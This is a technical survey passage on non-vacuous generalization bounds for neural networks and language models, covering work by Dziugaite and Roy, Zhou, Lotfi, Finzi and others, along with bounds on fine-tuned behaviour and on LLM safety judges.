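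The guarantee applies to a randomised predictor with weights drawn from the posterior $Q$. Shrinking $Q$ to a single point would make the KL term infinite under a normal prior. The average risk over $Q$ limits the share of bad draws, since at most half can have a true risk of more than twice the average. But the trained network is a single point, and the bound does not rule out that it is one of the bad ones.

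### Handwritten digits, 2017

Dziugaite and Roy built on 2001 work by John Langford and Rich Caruana, who applied PAC-Bayes to networks with two hidden units. Non-vacuous bounds for networks of realistic size seemed unattainable. Classical theory applied the same complexity penalty to every network of a given architecture, based on its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the architecture can label in every possible way. The VC dimension is usually at least as large as the number of weights. On MNIST, a first layer of 72 units already has more weights than there are training examples, which makes the classical bound vacuous.

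Dziugaite and Roy used a two-class version of MNIST, with the digits 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other, and 55,000 training images. They first trained fully connected networks in the usual way. They then centred a normal distribution on the trained weights, with a separate variance for each weight, and adjusted the centres and variances by gradient descent to minimise the PAC-Bayes bound. In effect, the procedure searches for the largest region around the trained network in which the average error stays low.

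Their prior was a normal distribution centred on the random initial weights. Those weights are independent of the data, and the trained weights are closer to them than to zero. No single width for the prior suited every case, so after training they chose one from a fixed list and accounted for the choice with a union bound.

For the network with one hidden layer of 600 units and 471,000 weights, the proved upper bound on the error is 16.1%, at 96.5% confidence. The randomised network's test error is 3.4%, and the original network's is 1.8%. The KL term is 5,144 nats (about 7,400 bits), which is less than a fiftieth of a bit per weight, while writing out all the weights would take 15 million bits. Using the relative-entropy form of the theorem also lowers the bound, since the square-root form would give about 24.5% from the same numbers.

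The result is below both Dziugaite and Roy's own standard of 100% and the 50% error of guessing between two classes. But it is loose, since they put the held-out bound at about 3%. The certified predictor also makes nearly twice as many mistakes as the network people would use in practice. Across six architectures, the bounds ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%. The largest network, with 2.4 million weights, had the highest bound, even though its ordinary test error was slightly lower than that of the network with the lowest bound.

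Dziugaite and Roy used the square-root form to get a bound of 135% for a seventh network, trained on random labels. The relative-entropy form would have given about 99%, which is below 100% but useless for a two-class problem.

### Compressed networks for ImageNet, 2018

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) compressed networks with tools that engineers already used to fit them on phones, and took the size of the resulting file as the code length. They set aside 72 bits to state the file's length first, which makes the code prefix-free.

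Zhou and colleagues first applied the plain code-length bound to SqueezeNet, an image classifier that other researchers had compressed to 0.47 mebibytes. This gave a ceiling of 98.6% on its ImageNet error. The bound applies to an ordinary, non-random network that someone might run on a small device. The ceiling is only 1.3 percentage points below the 99.9% error of random guessing, and it depends on the choice of inequality. They used a PAC-Bayes theorem by Olivier Catoni that is much tighter than the square-root form when the code is long. In the square-root form, the penalty alone would be over 100 percentage points.

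Their main result also uses the network's tolerance to noise. They started from MobileNet, another network designed for phones, and set 67% of its weights to zero. They replaced each remaining weight with the nearest value in a short list, called a codebook. The code consists of the positions of the non-zero weights, the codebook, and an index into the codebook for each of those weights. This took 452 kibibytes, compared with 5.93 mebibytes for the original. Next they added random noise to the weights each time the network was used, as Dziugaite and Roy had done. The network still worked, so the exact values carried some unnecessary information, which the PAC-Bayes calculation subtracts from the code's size. This removed 102 kibibytes, leaving an effective size of 350 kibibytes.

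The ceiling on this network's error is 96.5%, at 95% confidence. If an answer counts as right when the true label is among the network's five best guesses, the ceiling is 89%, compared with an error of 99.5% for five random guesses. The noisy network gets 35% of its training images wrong, and the pruned network, before rounding and noise, gets about 40% of the validation images wrong, so the 96.5% ceiling is more than 50 points above the real error. There was still no non-vacuous bound for larger classifiers of the time, such as AlexNet with 61 million weights.

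On MNIST with all ten digits, the same method gave an error bound of 46%, below the 90% error rate of random guessing. The network, LeNet-5, kept 1.5% of its 431,000 weights and had an effective size of 6.23 kibibytes.

Zhou and colleagues also estimated that the bound would be tight for a hypothetical ImageNet network with 10% training error and 30% test error if the network could be compressed to 30 kibibytes. The KL limit would then cap its test error at about 32%. Their own compressed network was more than ten times larger than 30 kibibytes and far less accurate.

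### Training in a small subspace, 2022

Pruning starts with a full-sized network and removes parts of it. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, instead kept the description short from the start of training. A network with $D$ weights normally has $D$ numbers to learn. They let training change only $d$ numbers, collected in a vector $w$, and computed all the weights from them:

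$$\theta=\theta_0+Pw.$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the random starting point and $P$ is a random matrix with $D$ rows and $d$ columns (not the prior). A random seed, agreed before the data arrive, generates both, so only $w$ needs coding. Lotfi and colleagues rounded its entries to a few levels, trained the levels together with $w$, and used arithmetic coding, which uses fewer bits for more frequent levels.

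For MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Lotfi and colleagues used $d=1000$ and seven levels. The entries need at most 2,808 bits, even if all seven levels are equally common, and the list of levels and their frequencies takes another 184. The classifier therefore fits into about 374 bytes, not counting the agreed seed and architecture. They also counted the bits needed to specify the tuned settings. Their longest list has 720 combinations of dimension, learning rate, number of levels and starting method, so identifying one takes less than 10 bits.

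The upper bounds on error were 11.6% on MNIST, 58.2% on CIFAR-10, 94.6% on CIFAR-100 and 93.5% on ImageNet, all at 95% confidence. Each is below the error rate of random guessing, though on CIFAR-100 by only 4.4 points. Most of the improvement came from the subspace. When Lotfi and colleagues replaced it with pruning and kept the other steps, the bound rose to 47.9% on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10.

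| Certified predictor | Code length or KL term | Bits per training example | Ceiling | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy, two-class MNIST | 7,400 bits | 0.13 | 16.1% | 50% |
| Zhou and colleagues, MNIST | 51,000 bits | 0.85 | 46% | 90% |
| Zhou and colleagues, ImageNet | 2,900,000 bits | 2.2 | 96.5% | 99.9% |
| Lotfi and colleagues, MNIST | 3,100 bits | 0.05 | 11.6% | 90% |
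| Lotfi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 9,800 bits | 0.2 | 58.2% | 90% |
| Lotfi and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 34,000 bits | 0.7 | 94.6% | 99% |
| Lotfi and colleagues, ImageNet | 380,000 bits | 0.3 | 93.5% | 99.9% |

On ImageNet, the code of Lotfi and colleagues is less than a seventh as long as that of Zhou and colleagues, yet the ceiling is only three percentage points lower. This must be because the newer network has a higher training error. Lotfi and colleagues list ceilings and code lengths but not training errors. Working backwards from the KL limit gives rough training errors of about 4% on MNIST, a third on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet. The ImageNet network of Zhou and colleagues got 35% of its training images wrong, so the newer record is for a much worse classifier.

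Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, reached a similar conclusion by experiment. They recomputed these bounds on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for training sets of different sizes. The compressed network's training error was large, and with more data it rose towards the test error. They conclude that this error mainly determines the bound, rather than the complexity term. The KL term stayed almost flat as the training set grew, which they count as a failure of the measure. Some of that flatness is built in, because the code length can hardly change when $d$ and the number of levels are fixed.

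The certified network here is deterministic, unlike the predictor of Dziugaite and Roy, but it is still far from one that people would use. An ordinary ResNet-18 misclassifies about 5% of CIFAR-10 test images, while the certified network misclassifies about a third of its training images. The lowest upper bound on CIFAR-10 error came from a small convolutional network with only slightly more weights than there were training images. With a ResNet-18 the bound was 74.7%. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds favour small models although larger ones tend to generalize better, and they leave open how to connect the compressed network with the uncompressed one. One way is to measure how much the two disagree on fresh inputs, as in the surrogate method.

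### Priors that depend on data

A generic prior is usually a long way from any trained network, so the KL term is large. A prior that has already seen similar data can be much closer. The theorem allows this, because the prior only has to be independent of the examples used to compute the empirical risk. One can therefore split the training set, fit the prior to one part $S_1$, and compute the bound on the other part $S_2$, which has $n_2$ examples. *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) gives the resulting bound as

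$$\mathrm{kl}\left(\hat R_{S_2}(Q)\,\|\,R(Q)\right)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_{S_1})+\ln(2\sqrt{n_2}/\delta)}{n_2}.$$

The posterior can still depend on all the examples, but those in $S_1$ no longer count towards the empirical risk or the denominator. If the prior uses half the data, the KL term has to fall by more than half to tighten the bound.

Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues showed in *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020) that using some of the training data to choose the prior can turn a vacuous bound into a non-vacuous one. They constructed a problem with 100 training examples in which most input dimensions are noise and the earliest examples influence the learned weights most. Even the best prior that ignores the sample, chosen with full knowledge of the data distribution, gives an average error bound above 100%. A prior based on the first 24 examples lowers it to about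 15%. On MNIST images, their data-dependent priors gave a bound of 11%, compared with 46% for Zhou and colleagues.

*Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2020) bounded the error at 1.5% on MNIST for a predictor with 1% test error, and at 18% on CIFAR-10 for a randomised predictor with 14.6% test error. These bounds are tight for ones computed from training data, but the exact binomial bounds from 10,000 labelled test images would be lower, at about 1.2% and 15.2% with 95% confidence.

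Lotfi and colleagues then tried data-dependent priors with their own method and got error bounds of 1.4% on MNIST, 16.6% on CIFAR-10 and 40.9% on ImageNet. They had searched over the dimension $d$ of the subspace, and the best value was zero, so the best certificate came from training a network on part of the data, leaving it unchanged, and measuring its error on the rest. For CIFAR-10, they used 80% of the data for training and 20% for the bound. The KL term almost vanishes, leaving a held-out bound with a small added term for the search.

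How to interpret the tight results depends on how much the network learned from $S_1$. Whatever it learned there is part of the prior and adds no penalty to the bound. If nearly all the learning uses $S_1$, the bound no longer reuses the training data in any important way, and an ordinary held-out bound would serve the same purpose more simply.

A prior can also come from a different dataset, which leaves the whole sample available for the bound. Lotfi and colleagues replaced the random starting point $\theta_0$ with the weights of a network trained on ImageNet, then trained on CIFAR-10 in a subspace around those weights. The code has to describe only the changes, which took about one kilobyte. The upper bound on error fell from 58.2% to 35.1% on CIFAR-10, and from 94.6% to 81.3% on CIFAR-100. The guarantee requires the pretraining data to be independent of the new sample, which is hard to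 check when that data comes from the open internet.

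## Bounds for language models

The code-length bound assumes a bounded loss and independent samples, but log-loss has no maximum and the tokens in a document depend on each other. Size is also a problem, because even at a few bits per weight, a language model's code runs to millions or billions of bits. Since 2023, researchers have found ways around all three problems.

### Capping the loss

If a loss always stays within an interval of width $\Delta$, the code-length bound still holds, with its penalty multiplied by $\Delta$. Mixing in a share $\alpha$ of uniform guessing, known as prediction smoothing, provides such an interval. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens its width in bits is

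$$\Delta=\log_2\left(1+\frac{(1-\alpha)V}{\alpha}\right).$$

With GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, this gives 28.9 bits for $\alpha=0.0001$, 22.2 bits for 0.01 and 15.6 bits for 0.5. More smoothing lowers the penalty but makes the predictions vaguer, which can raise the loss on a token by up to $\log_2\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$, or 0.015 bits at $\alpha=0.01$ and 1 bit at 0.5. In the first bounds for language models, from December 2023, Lotfi and colleagues tried eight values of $\alpha$ on each finished model and kept the best. Recording the choice adds only three bits to the code.

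### Whole documents as examples

The first method treats each document as one example and averages the loss over its tokens. OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, has 9 billion tokens but about 8 million documents. The penalty is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so counting documents makes it about 33 times larger than counting tokens would.

Such a large penalty requires a very short code. Lotfi and colleagues got one with SubLoRA, which combines two ways of training fewer numbers. The first, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), writes the change in each large weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. The second, the subspace method used for image classifiers, computes the entries of the thin matrices from a short vector, so only this vector needs coding. A vector of 25,000 numbers with 11 possible levels takes at most 11 kilobytes.

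Several versions of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights, were trained from scratch on OpenWebText. A bound on their loss is non-vacuous only if it is below 15.62 bits per token, which is the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens.

| Training method | Proved ceiling (bits per token) | Measured loss on validation text |
|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| LoRA only | 13.09 | 11.21 |
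| Subspace only | 14.59 | 13.85 |
| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 |

The SubLoRA ceiling is non-vacuous compared with uniform guessing, but the model it certifies is very poor. Based on its measured loss, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 1,500, compared with 1 in 20 for the ordinary model, and it often writes ungrammatical text. It also appears to do worse than a predictor that uses only token frequencies, though this comparison is rough because the earlier estimate of 9.7 bits for such a predictor came from a different web corpus.

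Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, so that word order carried no information, and the upper bound on bits per token was still lower than uniform guessing would give. They also trained larger models, with up to 849 million weights, and took the results as evidence that larger models generalize better. But the upper bounds ranged from 11.95 to 12.12 bits per token, and the bounds on the share of wrong guesses showed no clear trend.

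A held-out bound would be far tighter here, because the next token in a text serves as the label. Suppose someone collects 10,000 fresh documents and the ordinary GPT-2 model has an average loss of 4.35 bits on them. With $\alpha=0.01$, Hoeffding's inequality adds 0.27 bits at 95% confidence, which gives a ceiling of about 4.6 bits. The hard part is ensuring the documents are fresh, since web pages often contain text copied from older pages.

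### Tokens as examples

In July 2024, Lotfi and colleagues found a way to count every token. They treat the whole corpus as one long sequence, and compare the loss $\ell_i$ on token $i$ with the loss to expect there, given everything that came before:

$$Z_i=\mathbb{E}[\ell_i\mid x_{<i}]-\ell_i.$$

However strongly a token depends on earlier ones, $Z_i$ averages zero once they are known. The running total of the $Z_i$ is then a martingale, the mathematical model of a gambler's winnings in a fair game. Azuma's inequality limits how far such a total can drift. For a model fixed in advance and $m$ tokens,

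$$\Pr\left[\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m Z_i>t\right]\le e^{-2mt^2/\Delta^2},$$

which is the same limit that Hoeffding's inequality gives for $m$ independent examples. The rest of the argument, dividing $\delta$ among models by code length, goes through unchanged.

The larger sample size makes the bound less meaningful, because it covers only the average over fresh next tokens after stretches of text from the corpus. To show that this average still matters, Lotfi and colleagues estimated it for four sizes of GPT-2 and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other language tasks. But the four models differ mainly in size, so almost any measure that improves with size would correlate well with accuracy. The restriction matters less in antibody design, where biologists start from known sequences and choose which changes to make. For an antibody model with 94 million weights, the bound was 1.62 bits,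 compared with 4.86 for uniform guessing.

With billions of examples, a bound can be non-vacuous even if the model's code is longer, so ordinary quantization compresses the model enough. Quantization rounds each weight of a finished model to one of a few levels, and engineers already use it to reduce the memory and computation a model needs. Lotfi and colleagues took quantized versions of LLaMA2, a family of models from Meta, and measured their loss on Amber, a corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens. They didn't know Meta's exact training data, but the bound holds for any model the code can describe, however it was trained. Uniform guessing has a loss of 14.97 bits in this setting.

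| Model | Ceiling at 2 bits per weight | Ceiling at 4 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2, 7 billion weights | 4.28 | 4.49 |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion | 4.52 | 4.96 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion | 6.14 | 7.33 |
| LLaMA2-Chat, 7 billion | 4.54 | 4.83 |
| LLaMA2-Chat, 70 billion | 6.40 | 7.68 |

These models write well, and all their bounds are far below the loss from uniform guessing. But the largest model has the highest bound, despite having the lowest training loss. At two bits per weight, its code is 140 billion bits long. If the smoothed loss ranges over 20 bits, the penalty is about 4 bits per token, compared with 1.3 for the smallest model. GPT-2 shows the same pattern on OpenWebText, with bounds of 7.61, 8.50 and 10.47 bits for 124, 355 and 774 million weights.

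Lotfi and colleagues also tested whether a much simpler model could explain the 7.61 bits by computing the same kind of bound for Markov chains. A chain that uses no context, which is a frequency table, has a bound of 11.3 bits, lower than the SubLoRA model's 12.12. The bound falls to 10.5 bits with one previous token of context, but rises to 15.3 with two and 22.4 with four, partly because a chain with more context needs a much bigger table. A high bound doesn't prove that a chain predicts badly, so comparing GPT-2's bound with the chains' measured losses would be a stronger test.

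### Compute-optimal models

The small LLaMA2 model benefits from having about 170 training tokens per weight. Compute-optimal training, which gets the lowest loss from a fixed amount of computation, uses only about 20. The model then grows in proportion to the data, so more data no longer shrinks the penalty. With 4 bits per weight and a loss that ranges over 14 nats, Azuma's inequality gives a penalty of 3.7 nats per token at any model size.

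Finzi and colleagues reduced it in 2025 with a sharper inequality. Azuma's inequality uses only the range of the loss and assumes the worst about how often it reaches the extremes. Freedman's inequality uses the variance instead, but the true variance depends on the unknown data distribution. They proved a version that needs only quantities anyone can compute, by comparing each token's loss with the average loss that the model's own predictions imply. Write $C$ for the code length per training token in nats, roughly $L\ln2/D$ for $L$ bits and $D$ tokens. The smoothed, quantized model then has a true risk of at most

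$$\hat R+C\ln V+\Sigma\sqrt C+\sqrt{2C}+\text{(rise in loss from rounding)},$$

where $\hat R$ is the original model's training loss and $\Sigma$ measures how much the loss varies around what the model expects. The term $\sqrt{2C}$ pays for the smoothing. As in the token-level work, the risk is an average over contexts from the training data.

The bound has been applied to Pythia, a family of open models whose training data and intermediate versions are public. At 4 bits per weight, $C$ is about 0.14, and the terms $C\ln V$ and $\sqrt{2C}$ add up to 2.0 nats. The training loss is around 2 nats, so the bound is roughly 4 nats, compared with 10.8 for uniform guessing. The model typically gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 7, while the bound guarantees only about 1 in 55.

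The upper bounds fall as the models grow, mainly because the training loss falls. The variation in loss and the rounding error also shrink. But the two largest parts of the penalty stay constant as long as each weight takes four bits to encode. The penalty would shrink to zero as the models grew only if the length of the code increased more slowly than the number of weights.

### Coding the training run

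A prequential code describes a model by describing its training data. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender encodes the first batch of text using the model's predictions, which takes fewer bits if the model assigned the text a higher probability. Both then train on the batch identically and use the updated model for the next one. At the end, the receiver has the whole dataset and the trained model. The code length is the training loss summed over all the batches, regardless of the number of weights.

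Such a code is valid but very large, because it includes every unpredictable detail of the text. At a loss of 3 bits per token and 20 tokens per weight, it needs 60 bits per weight, almost twice the size of the uncompressed weights. Finzi and colleagues subtracted the bits needed to encode the data with the finished model, to leave only what the model had learned. The remainder grew roughly as the square root of the model's size. It was larger than the 4-bit code for all the Pythia models and, judging by their curves, would become smaller only at 20 to 30 billion weights. The remainder is also only an estimate, since no decoder could rebuild the model from that many bits.

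*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a code. It encodes a model called the student, which trains only on text it generates itself. A second model, the teacher, trains on real text and selects which of the student's samples the student learns from. The code records only these selections.

The selection relies on relative entropy coding, a way of sending a random sample using few bits. Suppose the receiver knows a distribution $P$, and the sender wants to give the receiver a draw from another distribution $Q$. With a shared random seed, both can generate the same numbered list of draws from $P$. The sender goes down the list, accepting each draw with probability proportional to $Q/P$, and sends the number of the first one it accepts. That draw has the distribution $Q$. Refined versions need little more than $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ bits on average. For example,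 let $P$ give two words equal probability, while $Q$ gives them 3/4 and 1/4. Sending one particular draw from $Q$ takes 0.81 bits on average, but the divergence is only 0.19 bits. Each message adds a few bits of overhead, so the method saves bits when draws are sent in large batches.

Each training step then goes as follows:

1. The teacher $Q_t$ trains on a batch of real text.
2. The student $P_t$ generates numbered candidate batches from the shared seed.
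3. The sender picks one, so that it has the distribution of the teacher's own text, and sends its number.
4. The student trains on that batch and becomes $P_{t+1}$.

The receiver can repeat the student's whole training from the numbers alone, without the teacher. Leaving out the overhead, the code length is the divergence between teacher and student added up over training:

$$L\approx\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(Q_t\,\|\,P_t).$$

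When the teacher and student already agree, the student learns nothing new and the code hardly grows. To keep them close, Qiu and colleagues average the teacher's weights over recent steps. They also periodically reset the teacher to a copy of the student and retrain it on real text until its loss returns to its level before the reset.

Nobody has produced such a code for a full training run, because the number of candidates to search grows exponentially with the divergence. Qiu and colleagues instead draw each batch directly from the teacher, which gives a student with the same distribution, and calculate how long the messages would have been. They report a limit on the expected length, but the bound needs the length of one particular code. They estimate that, for a model with 100 million weights, the two differ by less than 1% with 99% probability.

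### What the requential bounds say

The clearest numbers are for OpenWebText split into single characters. There are 96 different characters, so uniform guessing has a loss of $\ln 96$, or 4.56 nats per character. A predictor using only character frequencies would have a loss of about 3 nats. With 2 billion characters of training text, the upper bound on loss falls from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per character as the models grow from 1.7 million to 247 million weights, so the bounds are well below both baselines.

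Qiu and colleagues report the test loss of ordinarily trained models only as a curve, which lies below the bound and falls along with it. The certified gap, which is the difference between the bound and the student's training loss, is a better measure of tightness. With compute-optimal training, it is 0.26 nats at 247 million weights. The teacher is trained on each piece of text only once, so training and test loss should be close, and the bound is probably about a quarter of a nat above the student's true risk. By the formula of Finzi and colleagues, a gap this small requires a code of at most half a bit per weight. A code of 4 bits per weight would give a gap of at least 1.16 nats.

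A 2024 bound for GPT-2 small gives a lower ceiling than these for the same kind of text. It is 7.61 bits per token, or about 1.2 nats per character, since GPT-2's tokens average a little over four characters. That bound was computed from about twenty times as much text. Requential coding lowers the penalty for a given amount of text, which matters most when data is scarce relative to the size of the model.

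All these guarantees cover the student, with smoothed predictions, and not the teacher. The teacher is the model that trained on real text in the usual way, and nothing in the code describes it. To certify a model that someone has already trained, one would have to distil it into a student and then prove separately that the two behave alike. (Whether the student's code also says anything about how the model works is a separate matter.)

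### From token loss to behaviour

A bound on next-token loss applies to an average over pretraining text, so it is insensitive to rare failures. If a model has the maximum loss that smoothing allows, 22.3 bits, on one token in 10,000, this adds 0.002 bits to the average, far less than the looseness of any bound in this section. The loss also measures only how well the model predicts text, so a model gets a low loss for accurately predicting a web page full of bad medical advice.

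When a model answers a question, each token it writes becomes part of the context for the next. The bound covers contexts from the training text, and the model's own half-finished answer may be quite different. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that a bound on the quality of generated text might be more relevant than one on token loss. Fine-tuning takes the model's use even further from what the bound covers. The chat versions of LLaMA2 have worse bounds than the base models, but this isn't evidence that they are worse assistants, because Meta didn't tune them to predict web pages.

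*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a work on trustworthy AI systems, reports token-level bounds between 0.822 and 0.918 for LLaMA2 models fine-tuned on a set of instructions, and counts any value below 1 as non-vacuous. It then sets the rule that an adaptation with a non-vacuous bound "is certified safe". If the bounded quantity were an error rate, a bound of 0.822 would allow mistakes on up to 82% of tokens. Even a bound near zero would not show whether the model's answers do harm.

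A more direct approach is to bound the behaviour itself. The base model stays fixed, and the code describes only the changes made by fine-tuning, so the penalty can be small even for a large model. Lotfi and colleagues did this in 2023 for GPT-2 models fine-tuned to classify sentences. Their upper bounds on the error rate were 35.3% for spotting duplicate questions and 38.9% for judging whether a sentence is grammatical, both below the 50% expected from random guessing. But about 70% of the sentences in the grammar dataset are acceptable, so always answering "acceptable" is wrong only about 30% of the time.

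Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, extended the approach to generated answers. They study models trained by trial and error on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics problems and database queries. The difficulty is that a model chooses its words at random, with probabilities that depend on its weights. They get round it by drawing all the random numbers beforehand, independently of the model. The answer is then a fixed function of the prompt, the random numbers and the model's code, and the usual argument applies. With $m$ prompts, $k$ answers to each and a code of $L$ bits, the true success rate is at least the observed one minus

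$$\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\right)\sqrt{\frac{L\ln2+2\ln L+\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

For a code of 100 bits, 10,000 prompts and many answers to each, this is about 6.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. To get codes this short, Zhu and colleagues first train a teacher with no limit on its size, then train a student to imitate it by adjusting very few numbers. The student keeps 84–97% of the teacher's performance. The proved lower bounds on accuracy are within 6–11% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy and exceed the base model's accuracy by 9–51%. The base model's accuracy is a much more demanding trivial value than that of random guessing, since beating it shows that fine-tuning taught something that carries over to new prompts.

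Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, bound the error of judges, which are models that check other models' answers for safety. In the most extreme case, they adapt Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta with 8 billion weights, by changing one number in each of its 32 layers. Each number takes two bits and their common scale takes 16, so the whole adaptation fits into 80 bits. The guarantee covers the judge, not the model it checks, and assumes that the checked model, its instructions and the mix of prompts stay the same. Lamb and colleagues say that any change that alters the distribution requires a new calculation.

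Both methods give tight bounds because the base model is fixed, so its abilities add nothing to the code length. As with the image classifiers that started from ImageNet weights, the guarantee fails if the pretraining data contained the examples used to compute the bound.

A further problem is that a model's actions can change its later inputs. Zhu and colleagues' bound covers multi-step tasks if the environment always responds the same way to the same actions, as when a model runs its code against fixed tests. It can also allow for random responses if their randomness doesn't depend on the model. It doesn't cover live online tools or environments that change after training.

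## Whether a non-vacuous bound explains anything

A held-out bound can show that a network mislabels at most 6% of new pictures, but it doesn't explain why the network does so well. Learning theorists usually want that explanation, because a network with millions of weights could have simply memorised its training data instead of learning something that works on new data. They have therefore proposed standards for bounds beyond beating a trivial value.

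Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, list five properties a bound should have. It should be small, change with the network's width and depth as the real error does, apply to the network as trained, rise as more of the training labels are randomized, and fall as fast as the real error when training data is added. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, add that a bound should reflect differences between datasets and between training algorithms, take little computation, and rest on a theorem whose assumptions hold. They also note that the right trade-off among these properties depends on what the bound is for.

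With a large enough test set, a held-out bound stays close to the true error for any network and any data, so it does well in all of these experiments. But *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a measurement after the fact that gives little insight into why a method works. A bound can therefore be tight and behave correctly in every experiment without explaining anything. To explain the low error, it would also have to identify a property of the network, the data or the training that causes it.

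### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR10 after replacing every label with a random one. No network can beat guessing on new examples when the labels are random. A network with 1.6 million weights still fitted all the training labels, with the same settings and only somewhat more training time. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, compared with 85.75% for the same network trained on the true labels. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95% of a million random labels.

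These results rule out explanations based on a bound whose penalty depends only on the architecture and the number of examples, such as a penalty based on the VC dimension. With random labels, the training error is zero and the true error is 90%, so a valid penalty must be at least 90 percentage points. The same penalty applies with the true labels, so the bound is also at least 90% there, although the true error is about 14%. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that a small, simple subset of the possible networks could not have fitted the random labels, so training is not limited to such a subset.

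The PAC-Bayes bound that Dziugaite and Roy computed depends on the labels. With random labels, its KL term was 201,131 nats, about 39 times as large as with the true labels, which made the bound vacuous.

A counting argument shows why a bound of this type must get worse when the labels are random. The pictures and the model together determine the model's answers, so a model that reproduces 55,000 coin flips almost always takes about 55,000 bits or more to encode. That alone adds 59 percentage points to the bound on the error rate, which is then worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. With the true labels, the KL term was equivalent to only 7,400 bits. So the true labels must follow a pattern, and the network must have captured much of it.

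Still, the random-label test is easier to pass than it looks. For a network trained on random labels, a valid upper bound on the error can't be lower than the error of guessing. So any valid bound, including the held-out bound, distinguishes the two cases if it is below the error of guessing for a network trained on the true labels.

### Ranking networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained more than 10,000 image classifiers to find out which measures of complexity predict how well a network generalizes. They varied seven settings, such as depth, width and learning rate, and stopped training at the same training loss each time. They then compared the order in which each of about 40 measures put the networks with the order of their generalization gaps. (The generalization gap is the true risk minus the empirical risk,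 with test data standing in for the true risk.)

The score, Kendall's $\tau$, is 1 if every pair of networks is in the right order and −1 if every pair is reversed. Without ties, the share of pairs in the right order is $(1+\tau)/2$. A second, controlled score averages $\tau$ over groups of networks that differ in only one setting. The table gives some of the CIFAR10 results.

| Measure | $\tau$ | Pairs in the right order | Controlled score |
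|---|---|---|---|
| The true gap with some random noise added | 0.71 | 86% | 0.49 |
| Sharpness, adjusted for the size of each weight | 0.48 | 74% | 0.52 |
| Sharpness bound | 0.40 | 70% | 0.40 |
| Depth alone | 0.36 | 68% | 0.11 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.29 | 65% | 0.36 |
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.54 | 23% | −0.43 |

Sharpness measures how easily a small change to the weights can raise the training error. The spectral norm of a layer is the largest factor by which it can stretch its input, and the spectral-norm bound multiplies these factors across layers. This bound follows from a valid theorem, but it ranks most pairs of models in the wrong order.

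The sharpness bound depends on the worst change to the weights, while the PAC-Bayes bound depends on an average one. The sharpness bound is provably always looser, but it ranked the networks better. This is possible because a ranking depends only on order. If three networks have errors of 5%, 10% and 20%, bounds of 500%, 1,000% and 2,000% are all vacuous but rank them perfectly. Bounds of 6.5% and 6% for networks with errors of 4% and 5% are tight but rank them in the wrong order.

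A measure can also rank networks well without being related to the cause. Jiang and colleagues imagine a measure that reflects only a network's depth and is otherwise random. It would put 68% of pairs in the right order, because depth affected the gap in their experiments, but its controlled score would be only 0.11. More generally, a setting such as the learning rate may change both the measure and the error without either affecting the other.

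Averages can also hide failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures with 1.6 million comparisons. Each measure had at least one experimental environment in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change.

### More data and wider networks

Nagarajan and Kolter trained five-layer networks on different amounts of MNIST data, stopping each time once the network classified 99% of the training examples correctly by a fixed margin. With ten times as much data, the test error fell by a factor of about 2.7, but two well-known bounds based on spectral norms rose by a factor of about 4.8. The bounds rose because the trained weights ended up further from their starting values and the product of the spectral norms grew, which outweighed the larger sample size in the formula. These figures are for training on one example at a time, and the bounds behaved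 better with larger batches.

Valle-Pérez and Louis did better with a PAC-Bayes bound based on the functions networks compute instead of their weights. In more than 1,000 experiments with 19 architectures and five datasets, the bound tracked how error changed with dataset, architecture and training-set size. It doesn't capture the effects of width or the training algorithm, and they call the evidence that it is rigorous promising but not conclusive.

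Width is a hard case because test error can rise and then fall again as a network gets wider, a pattern known as double descent. Göring and colleagues widened a ResNet-18 in steps, up to 32 times, trained it on CIFAR-10 with some wrong labels, and measured two terms of their representation-based certificate at each width. The error of the nearest-neighbour decoder fell steadily, while the disagreement between decoder and network peaked sharply at the same width as the test error. This locates the problem in the network's last step, which turns representations into labels, something a single held-out error rate would not have shown.

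### Limits on whole families of bounds

Most bounds rely on uniform convergence, which means proving one margin that holds for every model in some set. The usual way to tighten such a bound is to shrink the set. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a problem in which this fails even if the set contains only models that training would produce, all of them nearly perfect on new data.

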